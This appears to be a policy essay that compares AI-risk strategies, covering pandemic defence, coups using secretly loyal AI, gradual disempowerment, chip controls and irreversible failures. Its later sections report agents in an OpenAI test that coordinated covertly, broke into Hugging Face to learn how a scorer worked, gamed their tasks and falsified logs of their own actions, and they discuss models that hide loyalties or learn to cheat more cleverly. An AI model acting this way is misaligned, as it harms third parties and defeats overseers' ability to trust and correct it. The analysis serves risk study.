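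Esvelt also wants governments to stop funding research that aims to identify viruses capable of causing pandemics, and to require those who do risky work to insure against catastrophe. So even this defensive programme begins by slowing risky research, much as Bostrom's original principle began with slowing dangerous technologies.

To detect outbreaks, he proposes sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and arriving flights, then searching for any sequence that is growing exponentially. This can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for, even one that has not yet made people noticeably ill. Once the pathogen is identified, more sensitive tests for it can map its spread. Detection gives the other defences time to stop an outbreak.

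### Keeping people from infection

The next priority is to keep society running. Esvelt calculates that about 10% of Americans work in food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing. If they stayed at home during a very lethal pandemic, the shortages could kill people who would have survived the disease. He wants each of these workers to have a powered respirator, which blows filtered air into a mask, and he thinks the device needs no fundamental advance. He gives a cost of $300 per person for a stockpile that would equip a seventh of the population, but it is unclear whether he means per worker equipped or per resident. In a country of 300 million, the total would be about $13 billion in the first case and $90 billion in the second.

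Respirators work only if people wear them, whereas cleaner indoor air protects everyone in a building without any effort. Aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, but ventilating ordinary buildings that much is expensive and often noisy. Esvelt puts more hope in ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 200 to 230 nanometres, usually called far-UVC. It kills viruses and bacteria but, unlike other germicidal light, doesn't seem to get through the outermost layer of the skin and eyes.

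The effectiveness of far-UVC light depends on how much of it people may safely receive. A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of the pathogens in the air. In 2022 one standards body allowed a daily dose of 23 millijoules per square centimetre on the skin, and another allowed 478. If a lamp spreads the permitted dose over eight hours and the air receives as much as the skin, it kills 90% of the pathogens every 20 to 40 minutes under the stricter limit and every one or two minutes under the looser one. Even the faster rate is too slow to protect two people in conversation. Esvelt would like them to have a millijoule per square centimetre every second, which over eight hours would be about 60 times the looser limit. He suggests lamps that brighten only when someone talks, coughs or sneezes. To compete on price, these would need far-UVC LEDs about 50 times as efficient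 as those of 2022.

He expects employers to pay for the lamps because ordinary infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. This seems optimistic at 2022 prices. Infections among ten people sharing 100 square metres would cost about $20,000 a year, so lamps costing $10,000 to $20,000 a year would have to prevent between half and all of those infections to break even. Prices would need to fall a long way before employers installed far-UVC without subsidy.

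### Why fast vaccines are not enough

Governments have put most of their effort into medicine. More than two-thirds of the money requested for an American pandemic plan was for biomedical work, and the G7 countries aim to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day, so testing, approval and manufacture take up nearly all of those 100 days.

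Esvelt compares this target with the omicron variant of Covid, which scientists sequenced on 11 November 2021. A hundred days later it had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe. A deliberate release could spread faster. Vaccines that work against whole families of viruses would avoid the wait, but he doubts they would be reliable against an attacker who prepares for them. Even a late vaccine would save many lives, particularly if masks and cleaner air had slowed the outbreak.

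### How much time defence needs

Some measures could be ready much sooner than others. Screening needs a law and software, and airport monitoring uses sequencing machines that already exist, so a determined government could probably have both within a year or two. Respirators still need a design, factories and a stockpile, which would probably take several years. Far-UVC would take longest. Esvelt's proposed trial, which would switch the lamps on at half of an employer's sites and compare infections, would take a year, and the lamps would then have to be installed in millions of buildings. These timings are rough guesses based on the steps involved. Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, and find little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against threats from AI.

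This is a serious problem for a strategy of defensive acceleration alone. If help with biological weapons spreads from closed to open-weight models as quickly as general capability does, the adaptation buffer is four to seven months, shorter than the far-UVC trial. AI can speed up some of the work. The stated purpose of OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme is to advance defensive acceleration, and Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve detection and crisis response as well as attack. But a better model can't shorten a year-long trial very much, or install lamps. The strategy looks much better over ten years than over two, and clean air suits Buterin's aims unusually well, since any building owner can install the equipment without asking a central authority.

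Slowing frontier AI would help if governments used the extra time to build defences. The one or two years that Amodei hopes for might be enough for screening, airport monitoring and perhaps the first respirators, but the two to five months that Lifland expects from a 60–90 day waiting period would be too short. A pause would leave existing open-weight models and biological tools in use, and MIRI's treaty would let specialised AI work continue. Pausing would also slow progress on AI that could help to develop vaccines.

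Restricting access can start soonest, and it may do less harm to defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. A software maker who can't use a flaw-finding model can't repair the flaws it would have found, whereas a respirator works whether or not its owner has access to an advanced model. Vaccine researchers are the main exception. An interviewee in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) proposes "tiered systems of access", in which legitimate scientists could still use the data most open to misuse. Someone would have to decide who counts as legitimate, and wrongly excluding scientists would slow medical research. Restrictions also have to be in place before publication, since they don't control copies people already have.

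## Which strategies concentrate power

Each of the four strategies gives somebody power over others, such as the power to decide which scientists may use a restricted biology model. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power, roughly, as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist. Power is unequally distributed today, but many people and institutions still have some. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that electoral democracies are home to more than two billion people, that even the largest national economy accounts for at most a quarter of world GDP, and that every company's share is below 1%.

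Neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is safe in itself, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Anyone who predicts disaster from concentration has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Researchers have described three ways this could happen. A small group could seize a state using AI that obeys only them, one company or state could gain a lead nobody can match, or people could gradually lose influence as their work stops being needed.

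### A coup that needs few people

Seizing a state by force has always taken many people, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle, even in established democracies.

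Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%. (The numbers are invented. Real plotters choose people they trust, and one refusal often encourages others.)

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a few people could get the AI they need:

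- A president or general replaces staff with AI that follows the leader's personal orders. Each replacement may have an ordinary justification, such as saving money. When the leader finally gives an illegal order, nobody lower down is left to refuse it.
- People inside an AI company secretly train a model to serve them. It passes its security tests, the armed forces adopt it, and it acts on its hidden loyalty later. If it also helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
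- A few officials or executives keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. In the flaw-finding case, they could collect unrepaired flaws in the government's own computers and tell nobody.

People who used AI to stage a coup would also risk losing control of the AI. They would have to put it in charge of weapons and government offices and dismiss the people who might have kept it in check, so the coup could leave no human in charge.

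### A lead that nobody can match

A company or state could also dominate by building AI far more capable than anyone else's. The usual argument is that a small lead widens once AI does most AI research, but a lead could also become decisive without getting any longer. If the leader stays four months ahead while AI makes everyone's research ten times as fast, those four months contain as much progress as 40 months did before.

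The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead, but argues that a few months would be enough to concentrate power. During that time a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligent systems, and some of the options those systems gave them would amount to taking over. In a scenario by Rose Hadshar, which she discussed with 80,000 Hours, the executives of one AI company come to dominate first the United States and then the world. They might not need an army, because a handful of people could control important political decisions by shaping what everyone else reads and believes.

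In one less dramatic scenario that Forethought lists, progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and governments cope with the arrival of human-level AI without much difficulty.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. Most of that risk involves heads of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy takes the lead in AI from democratic countries, or the leader of a democracy allies with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 percentage points, because their own government would probably notice the danger and could stop them. These figures rest on gut estimates, including those used in a simple model, so the ranking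 deserves more weight than the percentages.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without a plot or a sudden jump in AI capability. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. That need matters more than it seems because nobody has ever seen a society without it. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has been around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

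The process would go roughly like this:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income. Households have less to spend relative to everyone else, so businesses pay less attention to what they want. Young people also stop training for jobs that they expect to disappear.
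3. Governments get more of their money from taxes on AI profits and less from workers, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens.
4. The companies that gain use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws help them to gain more.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grows tenfold while the share of output that goes to people falls from 60% to 12%, people's income doubles, but they direct a much smaller share of the economy. This relative disempowerment might look like prosperity. It becomes absolute when AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford necessities.

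Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, because even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, each owner would still have a commercial reason to replace people.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while some essential work still needed people, those people would keep their bargaining power. Voters could also tax AI profits and share them out while they still had influence. Oil states offer mixed evidence on whether such an arrangement would last. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while several Gulf monarchies live on oil money and allow their citizens little say. This suggests that the institutions in place when the money arrives matter a great deal, though no oil state has ever stopped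 needing its people altogether.

### How concentrated AI is today

AI computing power is less concentrated in use than in ownership. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates who uses it, and Epoch AI also tracks who owns the chips.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| World AI compute used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 10–15% |
| Used by OpenAI and Anthropic together | 15–20% |
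| Used by these two, xAI, and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta | Probably under half |
| Owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, end of 2025 | 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 |

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from these large owners. This limits what either company could do alone, because an owner could cut off its compute if it tried to seize power. It also gives the owners influence over both companies, and Google competes with Anthropic as well as supplying it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, measures every layer on a common index and finds that concentration rises upstream from the models. It adds that a state with authority over such a bottleneck can cut rivals off and gather information about them. All five of the large owners are American, so the US government is in the strongest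 position to do both.

The leading developers' share of world compute may grow quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI warns that there isn't enough data to establish a trend, and the investment behind the growth may not continue.

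Among publicly known models, no company has a runaway lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capability index in November and was three points behind on another index. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the gap between closed and open models moves in cycles, in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, then others work out how it did so and catch up. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap has held steady at about six months even though the top American laboratories have vastly more resources. This is fairly good evidence that scale alone doesn't produce an ever-growing lead, but weaker evidence about the future, because it comes from a period when people did most of the research.

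The gap between the models companies have and the ones they release is harder to measure, and it matters most for a coup based on exclusive access. Companies don't always release their best models, so the lag measured in Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* probably understates how far open models trail the best closed ones. Anthropic had safety reasons for limiting Claude Mythos Preview, as OpenAI did for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. But keeping a dangerous model from the public leaves insiders as its only users, so someone outside the company needs to watch what they do with it.

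### Where power goes under each strategy

Unchecked development has the strongest case for preventing a single winner, as long as several companies have similar capabilities. Customers can then switch between them, and each company has a reason to expose a rival that misuses its models. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, mentions several ways large companies can keep newcomers out, including exclusive supply deals, bundled products, patent suits and control of compute. Competition could also stop limiting any one company's power if recursive self-improvement let that company get far ahead of the others.

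Competition does nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it drives the process. Five rival companies may keep one another from ruling the world while all of them replace workers as fast as they can. Competition may therefore prevent monopoly, as supporters of free markets argue, without preserving ordinary people's influence.

A national project puts the best models under one chain of command and removes the rival companies that could expose or resist their misuse. It also removes what nonplus considers the most important check on company leaders, a government outside the company. That check already works to some extent. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the US government banned Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and lifted the ban only after Anthropic promised more safeguards. If the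 government owned the model, a legislature or court would have to provide the check instead.

Central control has some advantages here. A legislature with access could inspect one project more easily than five, and an authority without competitors could require human oversight without losing business. A licensing body that leaves the models with several companies would keep some of these benefits with less danger of a coup. An international laboratory would put several governments in charge, though a small group of vetted staff would still have exclusive access to the models.

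A pause stops anyone from openly pulling ahead, but its design determines who holds the advantage while it lasts. Under MIRI's draft treaty, nobody could train a model with as much compute as the largest past runs used, so the companies with the best existing models would probably keep their lead. Plan A lets dozens of companies catch up first. A pause that covered training but not internal use would favour whichever company had the most capable unreleased model when it began. It also would not stop employers from replacing workers with the models they already had.

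A pause also gives power to those who enforce it, as its supporters admit. Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for MIRI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for an international halt, yet they rate its risk of a bad lasting outcome, such as a global authoritarian regime, as "mid". They rate lightly regulated development the same and a US national project "high". If only democracies paused, an autocracy would be more likely to overtake them, which is one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate.

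Defensive acceleration spreads capability, which makes exclusive access harder to obtain. If hospitals, opposition parties and foreign governments all have a model that is good at finding software flaws, a small group can't count on being the only one to know about a flaw. But publishing weights doesn't distribute the machines that run them. Someone with a thousand times as many chips can run roughly a thousand times as many copies of the same open-weight model, so control of compute would still bring power even if models were open.

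Spreading capability also helps people who want to do harm, and Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up in fields such as biology. A serious attack might also lead frightened voters to accept the central authority that Buterin wants to avoid. D/acc therefore disperses power only if its defences work well enough that people don't ask for central control.

### Do chip controls need mass surveillance?

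To enforce a pause or a slow joint programme, governments must know where advanced chips are and what they are used for. Several critics of Plan A called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The worry has some basis, since better algorithms could eventually make it necessary to inspect home computers.

Scott Alexander, replying in Astral Codex Ten, first sets out what the rules would require. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they run the code they claim. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China stop them.

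Alexander compares this with the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and prove that their stocks are secure, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors can check. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only about $14. He admits that doctors and patients suffer from paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but the system hasn't created a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

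Laptops and phones would stay outside the rules. A single H100 costs about $40,000, and linking many small chips together works badly. The largest decentralised training run so far has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used advanced chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. At current growth rates, Alexander expects production of these devices to reach about twice today's level in the mid-2030s. If that happened, governments might have to limit their sale or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

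On privacy, his comparison holds up well for the first several years, because chip rules would record less about individuals than the medicine database, which lists what each patient buys. The comparison is less convincing about leaks. Some controlled medicines reach people without a prescription, and society tolerates this because each diverted pill does limited harm. A hidden data centre could matter far more. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says the plan's designers expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would equal about 300,000 H100s, as many as in xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, although no single country would have all of them. The AI Futures Project nevertheless calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to turn its hidden chips into a decisive strategic advantage.

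The comparison also leaves out the off switch. Under Plan A, either of two governments could halt the chips on which much of the economy might depend, whereas no medicines regulator can stop every pharmacy at once. The worry here is coercion more than surveillance, and inspections don't address it. The ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 is another restriction, and Alexander calls it a real loss of freedom. He suggests that companies may stop giving models away by then if each costs $10 billion to train. That could happen, but if governments were sure of it, they would have little need for a ban.

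The strength of the surveillance objection depends mostly on how long the controls last. Alexander writes that stopping the progress of chips and algorithms entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and gives this as a reason to complete Plan A within a decade or two. So the objection is weak against registering chips for ten years but much stronger against an indefinite halt. It applies more strongly to MIRI's treaty than to Plan A, because the treaty could last for decades and also restricts research and requires monitoring researchers.

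### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Some protections could work under any of the strategies, such as a published model specification, which sets out how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such specifications. To prevent a coup, a specification would have to forbid the model from helping anyone, including the company's chief executive and the head of government, to seize power illegally. It would also have to cover the models the company uses internally. Outsiders can test a model against a published specification, but these tests don't reveal a secret loyalty that the model conceals, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend audits that look for such loyalties.

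They would also share access to the most capable models among several institutions. In the flaw-finding case, a parliament's security staff might receive the model on the same day as the spy agencies. Each extra holder gives thieves another target, but sharing the model with a few trustworthy institutions would add much less risk than releasing it publicly.

They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its AI. If an army splits its forces equally among three suppliers instead of using one, the chance that at least one system is disloyal rises from 5% to 14%, but the chance that at least two are is only 0.7%. Splitting therefore makes a coup less likely only if a coup needs more than a third of the forces. It also helps less if the suppliers train their models on one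 another's output, because a hidden loyalty might then spread.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests other ways for governments to divide authority over AI: open-source, public and private development side by side, oversight bodies that can demand documents, and expiry dates on any authority given to AI systems. It would also give states and citizens their own AI capabilities so they don't depend entirely on companies. But it warns that spreading authority too widely can set off a race to the bottom. The White House Accord is weak by these standards because its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

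Plan A's public research would make it harder to build a secret lead. It would also make it harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to someone, because outsiders could examine the training process. The plan would also ban new open-weight models, so people everywhere could learn how the best models work but not download them.

These safeguards would do little against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without secrecy or disloyal models. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, and they call for research on how to measure and protect human influence. Giving every citizen a share in AI companies might help, but legislators would have to pass the law while governments still depend on people's work and taxes.

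## Failures that cannot be undone

A catastrophe is irreversible if it leaves nobody able to repair the damage. Some protections, such as a tax on AI profits, work only if people adopt them early enough, because later nobody will have the power to do so. Similarly, engineers can shut down a dangerous AI system only while it still responds to them.

The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population within a few years, but the population eventually recovered. Bostrom's definition of a devastated civilisation, which starts at the death of 15% of the world's people, includes disasters of this kind. Extinction is permanent, and losing control of AI might be too, even if most people survived. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, calls the arrival of a superintelligence that nobody can control a "point of no return", and thinks it could come within 12 to 18 months.

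The death toll is a poor guide to whether a failure is reversible. A war could kill a billion people and leave the rest free to rebuild, while an AI takeover could in principle kill nobody and still be permanent. Andreessen worries about deaths caused by delay. Those deaths are irreversible, but a society that has moved too slowly can still change its policy.

### Only one try

In Buterin's environmental examples, such as the recovery of the ozone layer, one version of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it. Critics reply that this works only if each failure leaves someone who can notice the harm, find its cause and change course. Ozone loss took decades and left the scientists measuring it unharmed. A superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

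Tests on weaker AI systems also may not show how a system capable of overpowering people would behave. A weaker system may behave well only because people would catch it if it didn't. Faults are hard to locate, too. In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares explains that programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code. An AI model is the product of trillions of small automatic adjustments, and nobody can read through them to find the one that made it threaten a reporter.

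In a made-up example, developers build ten generations of increasingly capable AI, and each has a 5% chance of causing a failure from which nobody recovers. The chance of at least one such failure is about 40%. If people learn enough from each generation's smaller failures to halve the risk in the next, the total falls to just under 10%. Much of the dispute is about whether people can learn enough about irreversible failures from smaller ones.

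The objection doesn't apply to most of the problems defensive acceleration is meant to address. A hospital that loses its records to criminals, for example, can restore them and improve its security. The objection also applies to other strategies. Pacing, an international laboratory and any pause that eventually ends could all lead to someone switching on a superintelligence for the first time. The strategies differ in how much people would know by then.

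### Warnings and rival AI systems

One reply is that people will get plenty of warning. Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, defends this view against Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. Korman expects bad failures that fall well short of extinction, and thinks people can then learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop development. He suggests that if one company lost control of its models, another might notice, and the government could bomb the data centre. Shapira replies that he can't see who at the AI companies has the job of pressing a stop button.

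The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a reason to expect such warnings: any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. An AI planning a takeover might therefore have to try things out, and its early attempts would probably fail visibly. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that some later model will exceed people. This is a good answer to doubts that superintelligence is possible, but a weaker reply to Pinker's point about experiments. However, an AI could run many experiments inside computers that nobody was watching.

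In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving is far less hopeful that the answers will come in time. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

Another reply is that if many companies and governments had powerful AI, the systems still under control could help find and fight one that wasn't. If extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, people with somewhat weaker AI and most of the world's computers, factories and weapons would probably win. But the rogue system might be too far ahead, or the systems guarding against it might have the same fault, since companies train their models in similar ways.

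### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on both replies comes from July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face.

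The agents were trying to pass the test. An estimated 30–40% of the programs they had to attack could not be beaten in the required way, so many agents looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had produced them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Of the 533 agents active on their main message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some falsification. The examples Wijk and colleagues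 found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack at its height. Wijk and colleagues say it declined because many agents, including every coordinator the researchers could identify, had reached the end of their runs by the morning of 12 July, and because the break-in had revealed little about the scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them that day.

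The investigation had important limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential information from the published account. The investigators couldn't question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the rest, to read most of the records, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Their remit also excluded whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for judging how close the incident came to an irreversible failure.

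### What people infer from it

Amodei separates what the agents were able to do from what they were willing to do. He accepts that they did little damage, but thinks the internet takeover he fears could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, even if the agents behind it were no more willing to do harm than these. Because Anthropic's models have caused similar but less severe incidents, he wants every frontier company to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

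Paul Christiano helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible, later led safety work at CAISI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, he argued that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take control. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* quotes him as saying that such incidents have so far caused "very small-scale harms", but that scaled-up versions might cause irreversible ones.

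He also gives a reason not to rely on gradual warning signs. Training rewards models for high scores, and when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A fall in known incidents could therefore mean that models are behaving better or that they are hiding more of their bad behaviour.

Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He expects a lower risk in practice, because governments and companies will take some precautions, but still calls it exceptionally high. He admits that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any such number. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of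 control at 4% within a year and 15% within three.

He feels urgency because AI is progressing so quickly. Infobae reports his estimate that AI systems can now acceptably complete about 40% of one set of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each, up from fewer than 2% a year ago. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he believes AI brought more progress in mathematics during October than the previous decade had, and he asks what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way.

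There are good reasons to infer less. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and switched off some of its safeguards for the test. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in the record suggests a plan that would have continued after the test. The two elements that Christiano found missing are the ones that would have made the incident a takeover. Korman can add that people did respond, since OpenAI paused training and the heads of two leading companies called for pacing. Infobae also repeats Gizmodo's remark that a sense of urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that.

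The response was slow, however. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point out that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, but the public didn't learn how serious the problem was until August. This delay would hardly matter if dangerous capabilities were ten years away, but it would use up a quarter to a half of the available time if Amodei is right that they could arrive in 6 to 12 months. Stronger security would help, but researchers don't expect it to prevent similar incidents by itself, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

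The evidence on whether AI systems can check one another is discouraging. Copies of two different models worked together in the attack, although at least one agent judged it malicious and refused to take part. When Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the records, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. But both models in the attack came from one company, which had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. Models from rival developers might be less likely to help each other, but nobody has tested this on a similar scale.

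### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights is a smaller decision than building a superintelligence, but it is harder to reverse than almost anything else a company does. The developer also can't foresee everything the model will be able to do, because users may later train it further or give it better tools.

An irreversible act can cause harm that is reversible. If a developer publishes the flaw-finding model, criminals will have it for good, but it will become less useful to them as software makers repair the flaws it can find. Help with making a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer, until most buildings had clean air and vaccines could arrive in time. This is a reason to judge releases separately for each field instead of asking whether open models are safe in general.

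Waiting has option value, since a developer that holds a model back for six months can still publish it afterwards. But withheld weights may get out anyway. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports Christiano's worry that a far more powerful system, or the methods behind it, might also leak or be stolen if a company built it and then delayed its use for safety reasons. Christiano therefore wants better security before companies build such systems, so that they can later choose to wait without the model or methods getting out.

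### A regime that never ends

Loyal AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power and much harder for anyone to end the resulting regime. Autocracies usually fall because the ruler dies without an accepted successor, officials or soldiers change sides, the population revolts or a foreign power defeats them. AI could make each of these less likely. An AI system could keep following a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death, and the regime could store many copies of the system and compare them to correct any drift. AI soldiers wouldn't desert, and AI surveillance could find organised opposition early. If the regime had a decisive strategic advantage, no foreign army could remove it.

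For the regime to last indefinitely, AI would have to remove nearly all these causes, which would be hard. Suppose, for illustration, that an autocracy has a 2% chance of falling each year. It would then have an even chance of surviving for 34 years. If AI cut the annual risk by three-quarters, to 0.5%, the regime would have an even chance of lasting 138 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, AI would have to cut the risk by more than 96%, to below 0.07% a year.

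The argument also assumes that the rulers can make AI reliably loyal for centuries, when developers can't yet make it reliably obey the rules of a test. If they fail, the regime may end in loss of control, which would be no better. Even if the instructions never change, someone or something will have to interpret them in situations their author didn't foresee. People have interpreted the same constitutional wording in very different ways. Members of the ruling group could also quarrel, particularly if each has their own AI.

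The danger is still serious. A regime that lasted 138 years would outlive everyone who had seen it begin, and in that time it could do irreversible things, such as wiping out a minority. The weak points suggest that protection would help most by preserving several independent centres of power, including foreign ones, because these could still cause a collapse that loyal AI can't prevent from inside the regime.

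### Could a pause become permanent?

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay published on 30 November by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), uses the argument about irreversible mistakes against supporters of a pause. It argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that the present may be the best opportunity people ever get. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, takes nearly the opposite position. It says the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

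wolajacy sees two forces behind AI progress. One is Moore's law, the tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. The other is the rapid growth of investment, which depends on momentum, interest rates and the mood of the market. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, meaning a collapse of funding and interest. Progress would then depend on Moore's law alone.

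Even on these assumptions, "never" is too strong. If the compute for the largest training runs keeps growing about fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, it will increase a hundredfold in just under three years. If spending stopped growing and the same money bought twice as much compute every two years, a hundredfold increase would take about 13 years. If spending also fell by 90% and stayed there, it would take about 20. Better algorithms would shorten these times. Many people would die waiting that long for any cures AI might bring.

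Nuclear power is the most worrying precedent. American utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, and when the industry tried again, it had lost much of its experience. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. Fear and regulation only partly caused the cancellations. Many came before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs were rising. Utilities could also burn coal or gas instead.

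France and China kept building reactors after American orders stopped, so the technology survived. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 and has restarted more than a dozen since 2015. It could restart them because the plants and many of their staff were still there.

Genetic engineering is a more encouraging case. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year, and the work resumed. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria. That halt was short and narrow, and the scientists knew what they had to settle before it could end. Many countries have restricted editing the genes of human embryos for decades, without agreed conditions for lifting the restrictions.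 AI research itself recovered from two "winters", periods of reduced funding, in the 1970s and around 1990.

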